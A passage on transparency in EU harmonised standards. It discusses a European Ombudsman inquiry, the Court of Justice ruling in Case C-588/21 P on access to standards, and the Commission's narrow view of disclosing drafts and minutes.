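On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that the inquiry had found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions, which she can't force the Commission to follow.

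Access to the finished text is also a problem, because standards bodies sell their standards. In Case C-588/21 P, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The European Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because they form part of EU law and people must be able to know the law.

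The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission also argues that it must refuse access to this material to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, the European Ombudsman is more cautious, pointing out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

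The Commission's argument is strongest for unfinished drafts, which have no legal effect and may change. It is weaker for the minutes once the Commission has cited the standard, because the drafters' discussions could help a court decide what "reasonably attainable" means. Currently, a claimant could ask the Commission for the cited standard and read the exception the company relied on, but would have no clear right to find out why the drafters included it.
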